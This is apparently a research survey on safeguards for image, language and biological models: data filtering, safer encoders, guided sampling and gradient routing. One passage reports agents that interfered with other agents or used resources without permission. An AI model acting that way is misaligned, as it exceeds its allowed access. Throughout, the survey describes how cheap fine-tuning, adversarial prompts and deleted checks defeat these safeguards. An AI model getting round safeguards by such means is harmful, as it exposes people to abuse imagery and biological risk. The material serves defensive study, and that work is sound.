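In this experiment, replacing the text encoder with a safer one reduced unsafe images more than filtering did, and doing both worked best. The replacement was SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to suppress unsafe meanings. With filtered data, the model produced 9.6% unsafe images using SafeCLIP and 14.7% using ordinary CLIP, so the safety training accounts for about five points of the seven-point reduction from the original encoder, and the change of encoder type for the rest. With SafeCLIP and unfiltered data, the model produced 13.0%, less than the original model with filtered data. Both CLIP-based encoders scored about the same on the measure of human preference, somewhat lower than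 the original encoder.

The team also found and removed a single feature in the original encoder's output that separated unsafe prompts from safe ones, but the unsafe-output rate did not fall. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that much of the remaining problem lies in the generative backbone, which can compose unsafe scenes from individually safe pictures. They inferred this by ruling out alternatives and did not observe composition directly. This explanation is most plausible for subjects such as weapons and disasters, since a model can learn to draw a knife from cookery photographs and a flood from pictures of rivers and streets. Weapons and disasters together made up 4.3 of the 16.6 points.

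Whether a prompt produces an unsafe image depends partly on the random starting noise. The team ran 256 prompts 16 times each on the model trained on clean data. For 57% of the prompts no image was unsafe, for 2% every image was, and for about 40% some were. Someone who gets a harmless image can often get an unsafe one by running the prompt again.

Filtering has shown the same limit in released models. Creţu and colleagues cite studies that obtained explicit images from Stable Diffusion 2 even though its training data had been filtered.

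### Fine-tuning on safe images

Most developers keep training a model after pre-training, often to make its images more attractive. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on about 3,000 high-quality images that all four classifiers rated safe. Unsafe output rose in every model, including the one trained on clean data, where it went from 16.6% to 25.3%.

Fine-tuning did not change the models' ranking, but it reduced the benefit of filtering. The rate with clean data was 4.0 points lower than with the original collection before fine-tuning, and only 1.3 points lower afterwards. SafeCLIP kept more of its advantage. In a shorter version of the test, the SafeCLIP model's rate also rose by about nine points, but it ended at 18.6%, compared with 24.5% with the original encoder.

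The new images contained nothing unsafe, so the model must have become better at using what it had already learned. The team suggests that when a model draws more skillfully and realistically, a judge can recognize unsafe scenes more easily. If so, the earlier model sometimes drew the same scenes too poorly for them to be recognized. A developer who measures safety only before this last stage of training will probably overestimate how safe the finished model is.

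### How far to trust automatic judges

No person checked most of these images. LlavaGuard filtered the training images and was also the main tool for evaluating the output, so any kind of unsafe image it misses would stay in the training data and go uncounted in the results. Friedrich also helped build LlavaGuard, which was introduced in *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024).

The team therefore ran three other classifiers on every image. Their estimates of the amount of unsafe content varied widely, from 9.2% to 19.3% for the model trained on clean data. But every classifier gave that model the lowest rate among the models trained on large datasets, and SafeCLIP reduced unsafe output by every classifier's measure. The comparisons between models are thus much more reliable than the rates themselves.

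One of the three was the safety checker released with Stable Diffusion. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) found that this checker agreed with human labels on only 59.0% of 400 generated images, while the best of the three tools in that test reached 89.2%. Borderline images are especially hard to classify. In *SafetyPairs* (2025), general-purpose vision-language models often gave the same label to two similar images that differed in the feature that made one of them unsafe. Adversarial prompts probably produce many borderline images, so part of the 16.6% may be harmless images that a judge misclassified. The 1% rate on harmless prompts doesn't rule this out, because those prompts rarely produce ambiguous images.

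### Finding the children in a dataset

Creţu and colleagues studied a much narrower goal, preventing a model from generating child sexual abuse material by removing every image of a child from its training data. They chose to filter out images of children rather than sexual images because sexual conduct is harder to define. They counted any depiction of a person under 18, including paintings, sculptures and partial views of the body, because a model could learn a child's shape from a statue and the look of skin from photographs of adults.

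The team first measured how well more than 20 automatic methods find images of children. Some searched the captions for words such as "toddler", others estimated ages from faces, and others used a vision-language model to determine whether a picture contained a child. The hand-labelled test images came from two web collections, CC3M and LAION-Face. On CC3M, the best caption-only method found 58.8% of the children and the best image-only method found 87.9%. The best combination of caption and image methods found 93.9%, but it also flagged 35.0% of the pictures without children, and almost two-thirds of the pictures it flagged contained no child.

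About 7% of the images in the CC3M dataset show children. A collection of 2 billion images with the same proportion would contain 140 million images of children, and a filtering method that misses 6.1% of them would leave about 8.5 million in the collection. Processing all 2 billion images one at a time would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the method. Running many processors at once can shorten this but costs more.

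Filtering removed 27% of each collection. The team estimates that at least 9,800 images of children remained in CC3M and about 519,000 in LAION-Face, where the chosen method found only 87.3% of such images. The share of images showing children fell from about 7% to roughly 0.6% in CC3M and from about 12% to roughly 2% in LAION-Face. In experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, even those levels of contamination noticeably increased unsafe output.

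*How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimated that text-to-image models begin to imitate a particular person's face or an artist's style after 200 to 600 training images. The threshold may be different for learning what children in general look like, but even the smaller collection had many times that number of images left.

### How many attempts a filtered model withstands

To test this filtering, Creţu and colleagues trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions of both collections. They then measured how easily each model produced images of a child wearing glasses, their harmless substitute for abuse material. Glasses, like nudity, can change how recognizable a person is and whether they look like a child.

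The team measured Q, the number of attempts an attacker in its security game needs for at least a 95% chance of one or more successes. If a quarter of attempts succeed, ten attempts give a chance of 94.4% and eleven give 95.8%, so Q is 11. The team recruited 1,135 people online to judge the images and counted an attempt as a success if a rater was at least slightly confident that the image showed a child wearing glasses.

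With simple descriptive prompts, Q was 12 for the filtered CC3M model and 9 for the filtered LAION-Face model. When software searched for better prompts, Q fell to 9 and 7, not counting the attempts made during the search. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) reports that filtering forces an attacker to make up to ten additional attempts, which implies that the unfiltered CC3M model needed about two. Filtering thus lowered the success rate from at least three-quarters to less than a quarter, but each attempt takes only seconds, so the delay is trivial.

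Filtering also made the children in the images look older. Raters estimated the children's average age at about 7.5 for the unfiltered models and about 15 for the filtered ones. The filter therefore protected more against images of young children than against images of teenagers, although the law covers everyone under 18. The results are less certain for teenagers, because people easily disagree about whether a picture shows a 16-year-old or a young adult.

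### Filtering does not survive adaptation

Someone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it on the kind of images the developer filtered out. After the team did this with a small set of ordinary pictures of children, the filtered CC3M model needed only one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the filtered LAION-Face model needed no more. The children they generated still looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered models.

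The team also tested personalization, using pictures of three child actors who had become known only after the datasets were compiled. Five team members judged the results because the team thought it unethical to show strangers pictures of identifiable children without their consent. They found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models in how often the images showed a child wearing glasses or in how well they resembled the particular child. The test was small, but it showed no sign that filtering hindered personalization, which is the method that threatens a specific child.

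A better detector would not solve this problem. To imitate a perfect filter, the team chose a subject that could not have appeared in the training data: Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character first shown in 2022. Before fine-tuning, no prompt produced it. Afterward, 87 of 100 images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. The name contains the Spanish word for "kitten", which might have helped, so the team repeated the test with the letters scrambled and got 85 out of 100. A cartoon cat may be easier to learn than a realistic person, and only one researcher judged the images. Even so, the test shows that a model can quickly learn a subject missing from its training data and combine it with something it had already learned.

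Nichol and colleagues removed images of people of all ages from the training data and found that a thorough filter can stop direct misuse. It does not stop someone who can retrain the model.

### Damage to related subjects

Filtering out pictures of children also removes the other things in those pictures. Creţu and colleagues prompted their models for images of a mother, a woman and a playground. Raters judged the mothers from the filtered models to be older than those from the unfiltered models, by 12.5 years with CC3M and 8.8 years with LAION-Face. After filtering with LAION-Face, women and mothers also looked more often like paintings or dolls than like photographs. The same model produced far fewer recognizable playgrounds, probably because every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces in playground pictures are mostly children's.

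The team then tried filters that wrongly removed fewer pictures without children. This solved some of the problems with LAION-Face but created new ones with CC3M, where playgrounds became harder to generate. A larger collection would contain more playgrounds after filtering, so the model should still learn to draw them. But a larger collection would not necessarily correct the age of the mothers. Young mothers appear with a child more often than older ones, so the filter removes a larger share of them.

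A standard measure of image quality detected hardly any of this, changing significantly in only two of eight comparisons. Friedrich and colleagues used measures of the same general kind when they found that filtering does not reduce image quality. Such measures average over many subjects and can miss serious damage to a few of them. Their filter also removed a far smaller share of the data.

### What harmless tests can establish about illegal images

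*Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, lists the effect of incomplete data cleaning as an open problem. It recommends studying this effect with harmless substitutes because no standard test data exist for abuse material. The strength of the evidence from a substitute depends on the claim being tested.

The experiments with glasses show that a model can still draw children after current filters have been applied. This finding doesn't depend on an analogy, since children are what the filter was supposed to remove. The experiments also show that the ability returns after brief fine-tuning.

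The number of attempts is much less certain for illegal images. Glasses change a small part of a picture, and many ordinary photographs show children wearing them. A sexual image involves the whole body, and a model trained on clean data would have to combine subjects it had never seen together, so the real task could be harder than the test suggests. On the other hand, the team's models were small, and commercial models combine subjects better and are trained on collections in which a filter would miss many more children. Nobody knows which effect is stronger. The results are good evidence that filtering out images of children does not provide strong protection, but they don't establish whether a particular model would need 12 attempts or 1,000.

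Even if a future filter raised Q for glasses to several thousand, that would not prove the model safe, because offenders may use other methods and tolerate days of computing. Creţu and colleagues argue that developers should aim for models that offenders no longer find useful, which would require knowing more about what offenders look for.

Ratings from automatic judges support even fewer conclusions about illegal content, because a picture does not show whether the person in it consented. Friedrich and colleagues say their results are not evidence about whether any model can produce illegal material.

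### Why the two teams value filtering differently

Friedrich and colleagues recommend filtering as an effective first layer of protection that takes few resources. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering out children gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones. Their measurements conflict less than their conclusions. If an attacker draws adversarial prompts at random from Friedrich's test set, the 22.8% success rate with the original data gives a Q of 12 attempts, and the 18.3% rate with clean data gives a Q of 15. By this measure, filtering added three attempts in Friedrich's study and up to ten in Creţu's, even though Creţu's is more skeptical of filtering.

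The teams disagree mainly about what a safeguard has to achieve. Friedrich and colleagues ask how often a model gives an unsafe answer across many requests. For a service with millions of users, producing one-fifth fewer unsafe images reduces harm, especially if the filter removes only 1.2% of the training data. Creţu and colleagues ask whether a determined offender can get a single image, and a few more attempts make no difference to that person. Their filter also discarded more than a quarter of the data and changed how the models drew women.

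The additional attempts may still be useful when a model is hosted, because someone who needs 12 attempts instead of two gives the provider more chances to notice and suspend the account. Offenders can, however, spread their requests over several accounts. Creţu and colleagues tested filtering by itself and consider its value alongside other safeguards an open question.

Friedrich and colleagues argue that in open-weight models, protection built in during training lasts longer than a separate filter that users can delete. Their results support this only in part, since clean data kept about a third of its advantage over the original collection after fine-tuning. Filtering can still make a difference when people use a downloaded model unchanged. Creţu and colleagues found that it gives almost no protection against someone willing to retrain the model.

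## Filtering in language and biological models

Filtering gives image models little lasting protection, because they can compose unwanted pictures from ordinary ones and quickly learn a missing subject. Facts are harder to derive from other material. A language model trained on no text about a drug cannot work out the safe dose from text about grammar, history and cooking. Filtering might therefore give longer-lasting protection when a harmful ability depends on a large body of specialized knowledge. Researchers have tested this idea mainly in biology and medicine, partly because developers worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

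### Leaving dangerous biology out of a language model

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, removing different amounts of biology from the text for each. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and processed 550 billion tokens.

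The filter has two stages. Software first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model compiled from about 24,000 biology papers. About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checks, so they stay in the collection. A classifier then separates unwanted material from ordinary biology in the rest. Because the word search clears most documents, the classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

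The team applied the classifier only to the last 50 billion tokens of training text, where it cleared almost half of the documents the blocklist flagged. They removed every flagged document, 8.4% of the total, from the main body of text and accepted the loss of much harmless material. A stricter version of the filter used only the blocklist for all of the text.

To measure the effect, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge closely related to dangerous biology. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so a model can beat chance without knowing any biology. The team therefore dropped every item whose answer three other models could guess from the choices alone, leaving 868 items. In a harder version, the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and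 their scores on subjects outside biology did not decline overall.

The team then fine-tuned the models on biology papers to try to restore the missing knowledge. Previous safeguards, which developers add after the main training run, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the most the team tried. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles also failed to restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the best of the other safeguards.

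Ten thousand steps is a large improvement, but running that many is inexpensive. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would take less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands, and argue that the data may be the real obstacle. The papers they used for the attack belong to a group of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make. Dangerous material should be harder to collect, though nobody has measured how much harder.

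### When the user supplies the missing information

A filtered model can still use facts it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A search tool that feeds web pages to the model could have the same effect.

Circuit breaking, which disrupts a trained model's internal processing of chosen topics, made the models worse at using the supplied text. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination of defenses withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. The team also tried adding false biology to the training data, but this often raised the filtered models' test scores instead of lowering them.

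This weakness matters less if the information is easy to find, since a person could read it without the model's help. It can be useful in a hosted model, because the provider can give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. For open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defenses but advises developers not to rely on it alone, partly because of this weakness. Image editors have a similar weakness, because a user can upload a photograph of a classmate whose appearance the model could not have learned from its training data.

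### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document filter keeps or discards a whole text, even if only one sentence in it contains the unwanted material. The language model GPT-2 learned some basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French phrase, and removing every such page would have discarded a great deal of English. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore remove individual tokens. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tested whether they could remove medical knowledge while keeping closely related knowledge of biology.

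One study tested two ways to filter medical tokens during training. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. Removal also masks the loss, but it replaces each medical token with a blank marker so that the model never reads the original token.

Both methods need a label for every token, but no such labels existed. Rathi and Radford created them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. They chose 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

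Running this tool on the whole training collection would have been too expensive, so it labelled a sample of 8.2 million tokens, and a much smaller classifier was trained on those labels. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing. On web text, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.89 out of 1. Because the labels it learned from contain errors, this score measures agreement with the labelling method more than correctness.

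At equal damage to medical knowledge, removing tokens did less harm to biology than removing documents. Rathi and Radford also trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to see how the effect changes with size. They express the damage as a slowdown,

S = C / C₀,

where C is the computing power used to train the filtered model and C₀ is the amount with which an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, S was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. In other words, the model that had lost its medical tokens was as poor at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other sciences or the humanities and a slight loss in biology.

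Filtering has a larger effect on larger models because they gain more from the data that the filter removes. As models grow, filtered ones improve at medicine much more slowly than unfiltered ones. This is encouraging for commercial developers, whose models are far larger than any in these experiments, although nobody has published a controlled test at that scale.

### How quickly retraining restores the knowledge

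Fine-tuning can restore the missing knowledge with less training than a 7,000-fold slowdown suggests, because it starts from a model that already knows the language and much of the related science. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. The model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as one treated with RMU, a widely used method for making a trained model forget a topic. The model with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many.

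Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated this kind of test and added a new method. They filtered out the most medical documents, up to 20% of the text, and then inserted one extra step after every 50 ordinary training steps. The extra step made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

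| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, recovery after suppression took 2.09 million tokens of training, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. Suppression barely affected the model's predictions of general text but harmed its performance on biology somewhat more than filtering alone did. Recovery still required little training, only about 0.01% as much text as the model was originally trained on.

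These figures seem to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, whose filtered model resisted 300 million tokens, while this one recovered after 100,000. The models and filters differed, but the tests may also explain the gap. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, and a model may quickly pick up the vocabulary and style of such papers without learning many facts. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about the facts. In *DETER*, the suppressed models remained worse than the filtered ones at medical questions well after their predictions of medical papers had recovered, which supports this explanation. A developer who wants to know whether dangerous knowledge has returned should therefore test for it directly.

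### Viral sequences in biological models

Some models learn from biological sequences much as language models learn from text. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden parts of the chain of amino acids that makes up a protein, and a genome model does something similar with DNA. Such models can help predict how a mutation changes a protein, which is useful for designing drugs and vaccines but could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

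Developers usually release biological models with open weights, and their main safeguard has been to leave viral data out of the training set. The genome model Evo 2 was trained without viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include all animals and plants. The open version of the protein model ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Both models were poor at predicting the effects of mutations in the excluded viruses, and ESM3 lost little of its ability with other proteins.

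Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that the data exclusion in Evo 2 held up only in part. Fine-tuning quickly restored some of the missing ability, and the improvement carried over to close relatives of the viruses used for fine-tuning, but much less to distant ones. Even before fine-tuning, the released model's internal activity contained some useful information about the excluded viruses. The researchers compared Evo 2 with a different model trained on viruses, so their results cannot show exactly how much ability the exclusion removed.

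Maiwald and colleagues trained the same protein model with and without viral data, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering mainly limited how much larger models improved on viral proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered version gained only 36% as much as the unfiltered one at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. The 36% figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of 13% to 60%.

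The filter's effect also varied widely between viruses. Most of the lost ability was in one family, which the unfiltered model had learned best. The filter made little difference to predictions about mutations in several other families, apparently because the model was already weak there. When the team excluded only some families, the damage was mostly limited to those families. A developer could therefore exclude a few viruses of concern and keep the rest for research.

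Fine-tuning on the missing data restored nearly all of the lost performance. Larger models cost more to fine-tune, but even the largest required less than $80 of computing. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to restrict access to the models or the most sensitive data. For many viruses, data controls would come late because most of the relevant sequences are already public. The team trained each model only once and measured prediction, so the results do not show how much any of these models would help someone cause harm.

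### Broad knowledge and narrow behavior

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, states that filtering seems more effective for "broad domains of knowledge" than for "narrower behaviours". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering can create a lasting safeguard, while filtering out niche scientific topics or simple tendencies such as toxicity does not. Stephen Casper worked on both documents and on *Deep Ignorance*, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

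For narrower behaviors, Bengio and colleagues cite the evaluation of Evo 2 and a study of toxic language. Evo 2 is a weak example because knowledge of viral genomes is not a behavior and the excluded viruses are a very large group. Maiwald and colleagues later left every known viral protein and its close relatives out of the training data, and cheap fine-tuning reversed that too. Their filter would cost an attacker roughly as much to undo as the one O'Brien and colleagues describe in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues call their result strong because earlier safeguards failed much sooner, while Maiwald and colleagues call theirs weak because almost anyone could afford the attack.

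Filtering toxic text out of training data reduced toxic output in two studies, but it can interfere with the later training that developers also rely on to make a model polite. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic language but were also the worst at recognizing it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), models trained on more toxic text were more toxic at first but easier to correct afterwards.

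Filtering out knowledge does not necessarily cause the same problem. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the model with token removal learned to do so twice as reliably as the unfiltered one. They suggest that such a model only has to detect that a subject is unfamiliar. Recognizing an insult is harder because insults can consist of ordinary words. The advantage depends on how the developer filters, since the model with document filtering was poor at learning to refuse medical questions and also refused many harmless requests.

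Filtering can also change a model's tendencies. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed most discussion of AI from a language model's training text, because the model might learn to imitate treacherous machines in stories. In multiple-choice scenarios, the filtered model chose the harmful action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. Keeping the original text and adding invented examples of AI systems behaving well reduced the rate to 9%.

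A tendency can also survive when a developer removes every visible instance of it from the training data. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on AI-written records of software agents at work, some of which interfered with other agents or used resources without permission. Deleting those actions from the records did not make the resulting model any less prone to misbehave, but using records that were harmless from the start did. The tendency apparently came from the way the AI had written the whole record, so removing particular passages didn't eliminate it.

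O'Brien and colleagues propose distinguishing precise knowledge from tendencies that don't require it, such as rudeness. A filter can find and remove the small share of documents that precise knowledge comes from, but a model can pick up such tendencies from almost anywhere. This distinction fits the results above better than breadth does. It also fits the image experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, in which filtering reduced nudity but had no consistent effect on hateful scenes.

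How long the protection lasts also depends on how much material an attacker needs to teach the model what it lacks, and how hard that material is to get. Teaching a model expert knowledge of dangerous biology may require thousands of specialized documents, but an image model can learn the appearance of children, or of one particular person, from a small set of ordinary photographs. Developers of image generators therefore cannot expect the durability reported in *Deep Ignorance*, even with an equally good filter.

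The distinction is less helpful where harmful and legitimate uses require the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit a model's ability to attack computer systems without making it worse at defending them. They also cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, a language model that OpenAI released with open weights, and explain that comparisons are difficult because developers often do not disclose how much data they removed.

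## Architectural choices that limit harmful output

A developer who cannot find every harmful example in the training data can still design the architecture to limit what the model produces in response to harmful requests. The safety checker in Stable Diffusion 1.x failed to do this because the rest of the model ran just as well without it. The effectiveness of a safeguard in an open-weight model depends on how much a person would have to rebuild after removing it.

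### A text encoder that discards unsafe meanings

If the text encoder produces almost the same embedding for "a man bleeding in the street" as for "a man in the street", there is little in the embedding to steer the backbone toward a violent image.

In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) built such an encoder by fine-tuning CLIP, whose text encoder is used in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They did not retrain CLIP on clean data because they judged that nobody could yet clean data well enough at that scale. Their method needs sets of four examples: a harmless image, its caption, an unsafe version of the caption, and a matching unsafe image. No such collection existed, so they fine-tuned a language model to rewrite harmless captions as unsafe ones and used an image generator to illustrate them. This produced 165,000 sets in 20 categories, including nudity, violence, theft and drug use.

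Let T be the text encoder during fine-tuning, T₀ a frozen copy of the original, t a harmless caption and t* its unsafe version. Two of the quantities that the training minimizes, averaged over all captions, are

redirection = −cos(T(t*), T₀(t))

preservation = −cos(T(t), T₀(t)),

where cos is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Redirection moves the unsafe caption to the place where the original encoder put the harmless one. Preservation keeps harmless captions where they were, since redirection alone would damage the encoder's handling of ordinary prompts. Further terms match unsafe captions with harmless images, and the image half of CLIP gets the same treatment. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025), a successor, aims to preserve more of what the original encoder had learned.

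Safe-CLIP leaves the embeddings of harmless captions in place, so a developer can put it into a finished Stable Diffusion 1.4 without retraining the backbone. In experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, 9.6% of the images from a model with a CLIP encoder made safer in this way were unsafe, compared with 16.6% for the model with the original encoder. Most other encoders are harder to swap in, because the backbone learns during pre-training to use one encoder's embeddings, and an encoder of another design arranges its embeddings differently. A developer who wants a different kind of encoder therefore has to choose it before pre-training.

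Safe-CLIP is less effective when added to an existing model. In *Disciplined Diffusion*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested it in Stable Diffusion 1.4 on four sets of prompts that tend to produce nudity. An automatic detector found 34% to 48% fewer exposed body parts than in images from the unmodified model. But on three of the four sets, the images matched the unsafe prompts slightly better than the unmodified model's images did, whereas redirection should make them match less well. Results on harmless prompts were only slightly worse.

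Safe-CLIP is convenient because it is compatible with the original encoder, but this also means anyone with the weights can easily put the original back. Removal might be harder if the backbone had been trained with the safe encoder from the start. However, Safe-CLIP stays close to the original on harmless text, so the original might still work even then. There seems to be no published test of this.

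### Steering away from a concept during sampling

Because a diffusion model works in steps, the software can correct its course at each one. Most software already steers toward the prompt with a technique called classifier-free guidance. At every step the backbone estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt (εₚ) and once without it (ε₀), and the software exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε₀ + s(εₚ − ε₀),

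where s sets how closely the image follows the prompt. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, added a third estimate, εᵤ, for a written list of unwanted concepts such as nudity, violence and cruelty. The estimate becomes

ε̄ = ε₀ + s[(εₚ − ε₀) − μ(εᵤ − ε₀)].

The software calculates μ separately for each number in the latent. μ is zero wherever εₚ − εᵤ is at or above a small threshold, which is meant to indicate that the prompt is not leading toward the unwanted concept. Elsewhere μ grows with the size of the difference, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose for one number ε₀ is 0, εₚ is 0.2, εᵤ is 0.3 and μ is 1. Ordinary guidance changes the estimate by 0.2s, while safe guidance changes it by (0.2 − 0.3)s = −0.1s, in the opposite direction.

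The software limits damage to the picture in two ways. It makes no corrections during the first steps, because they determine the overall composition. It also adds a running average of earlier corrections, which speeds up the change wherever the corrections keep pointing the same way.

This method needs no training, and a provider can change the list of concepts by editing a sentence. The third estimate increases the computation in each step by about half. The method depends on the model having learned what the unwanted concepts look like. A model trained on thoroughly filtered data would have learned less about them, so combining data filtering with this method may achieve less than their separate results suggest.

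Guidance helps people who never asked for anything unsafe. Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion prompts containing only a nationality or country and the word "body", for 50 countries. On average, 35% of the images contained explicit nudity, and for Japan more than 75% did. The training data had the same bias. A filter on finished images would block many of these results, whereas a model with guidance can still return a picture.

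The extra term is in the sampling code and doesn't change the weights, so anyone who runs the model can leave it out. Schramowski and colleagues saw how likely this was when a public image service built on Stable Diffusion gave them images that the model's standard safety checker would have withheld.

### Disciplined Diffusion

Zhang and colleagues designed Disciplined Diffusion for hosted services, where an attacker can keep rewording a refused prompt until one version passes the filter. The attacker can learn something from each refusal about what the filter blocks, so the system returns an altered picture instead of refusing.

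The system first compares the encoded prompt with its 11 nearest neighbors in a stored bank of harmful prompts and its 11 nearest in a bank of harmless ones. It uses several neighbors of each kind because a reworded harmful prompt may not resemble a particular known harmful prompt, but it is unlikely to resemble the harmless ones as a group. A small network turns the two comparisons into a safety score. If the score is too low, the model generates a provisional image that the user does not see. The system divides the image's latent into patches, disturbs one patch at a time, and measures whether the image becomes less similar to the harmful concepts. It then blurs the patches that reduce this similarity most when disturbed.

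The table compares this system with others on Stable Diffusion. The middle column shows the reduction in exposed body parts across the four sets of unsafe prompts. The last column shows how well images match 25,000 harmless prompts, and higher is better.

| Safeguard | Reduction in detected nudity | Match with harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 0% | 24.56 |
| Filtered training data (Stable Diffusion 2.1) | 48–66% | 24.53 |
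| Safe-CLIP | 34–48% | 24.21 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, weakest setting | 5–14% | 24.57 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium setting | 26–45% | 24.17 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong setting | 51–71% | 23.57 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 74–83% | 23.03 |
| Disciplined Diffusion | 97–99.7% | 24.45 |

At each stronger setting, Safe Latent Diffusion removes more nudity but follows harmless prompts less closely. Disciplined Diffusion largely avoids this trade-off because it changes an image only when the prompt looks suspicious.

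The paper's near-perfect results should be treated with caution. On one set of prompts, the main comparison gives a reduction of 99.5%, but a later test of the full system on the same set gives 92.8%. The paper describes blurring, but in its example images the people are fully clothed and the scene has changed, which blurring cannot do. In a separate test at the recommended setting, Stable Diffusion's own safety checker still classed 14% to 20% of the results as harmful, depending on the prompts. At the average rate of about 17%, an attacker who drew prompts at random from these sets would need 16 attempts for a 95% chance of a harmful image. The true number could be much higher or lower, because the checker's classifications often differ from people's judgments.

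Like the original safety checker, Disciplined Diffusion is separate from the weights, so a person who downloads the model can run it without the scoring and blurring.

### Putting harmful knowledge where it can be deleted

A safeguard that survives the release of a model's weights has to change the weights themselves. Ordinary training spreads knowledge of a subject across a model's parameters, so a developer who wants to delete it afterwards cannot easily tell which ones to remove. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) proposed deciding in advance where the model should store that knowledge.

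During training, software works backward from the model's error to calculate a gradient for each parameter, which indicates how to change the parameter to reduce the error. Gradient routing blocks or weakens some of these signals depending on the example. For a component v whose output feeds into components u, the routed gradient is

∂̃L/∂̃v = Σᵤ α(v,u) · ∂̃L/∂̃u · ∂u/∂v,

where L is the error and the developer chooses α for each kind of example. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training. Setting one to 0 stops the example from teaching anything through that connection.

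Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, use a simpler rule for language models. They divide the parameters into a small removable group and a large permanent one. Examples labelled harmful update only the removable group. For examples labelled harmless, the software switches off the removable group, so the permanent group learns to work without it. Examples with no confident label update both groups, as in ordinary training. After training, the developer sets every removable parameter to zero.

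This method is attractive mainly because it can work even when the labels miss much of the harmful material. Cloud and colleagues call the effect absorption. Once the removable group has learned about a subject from labelled examples, it also responds to similar unlabelled ones. This reduces the error on those examples, so the permanent group has less to learn from them. In one experiment, the team routed only the word "California" to a chosen place in a language model, and related words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that place.

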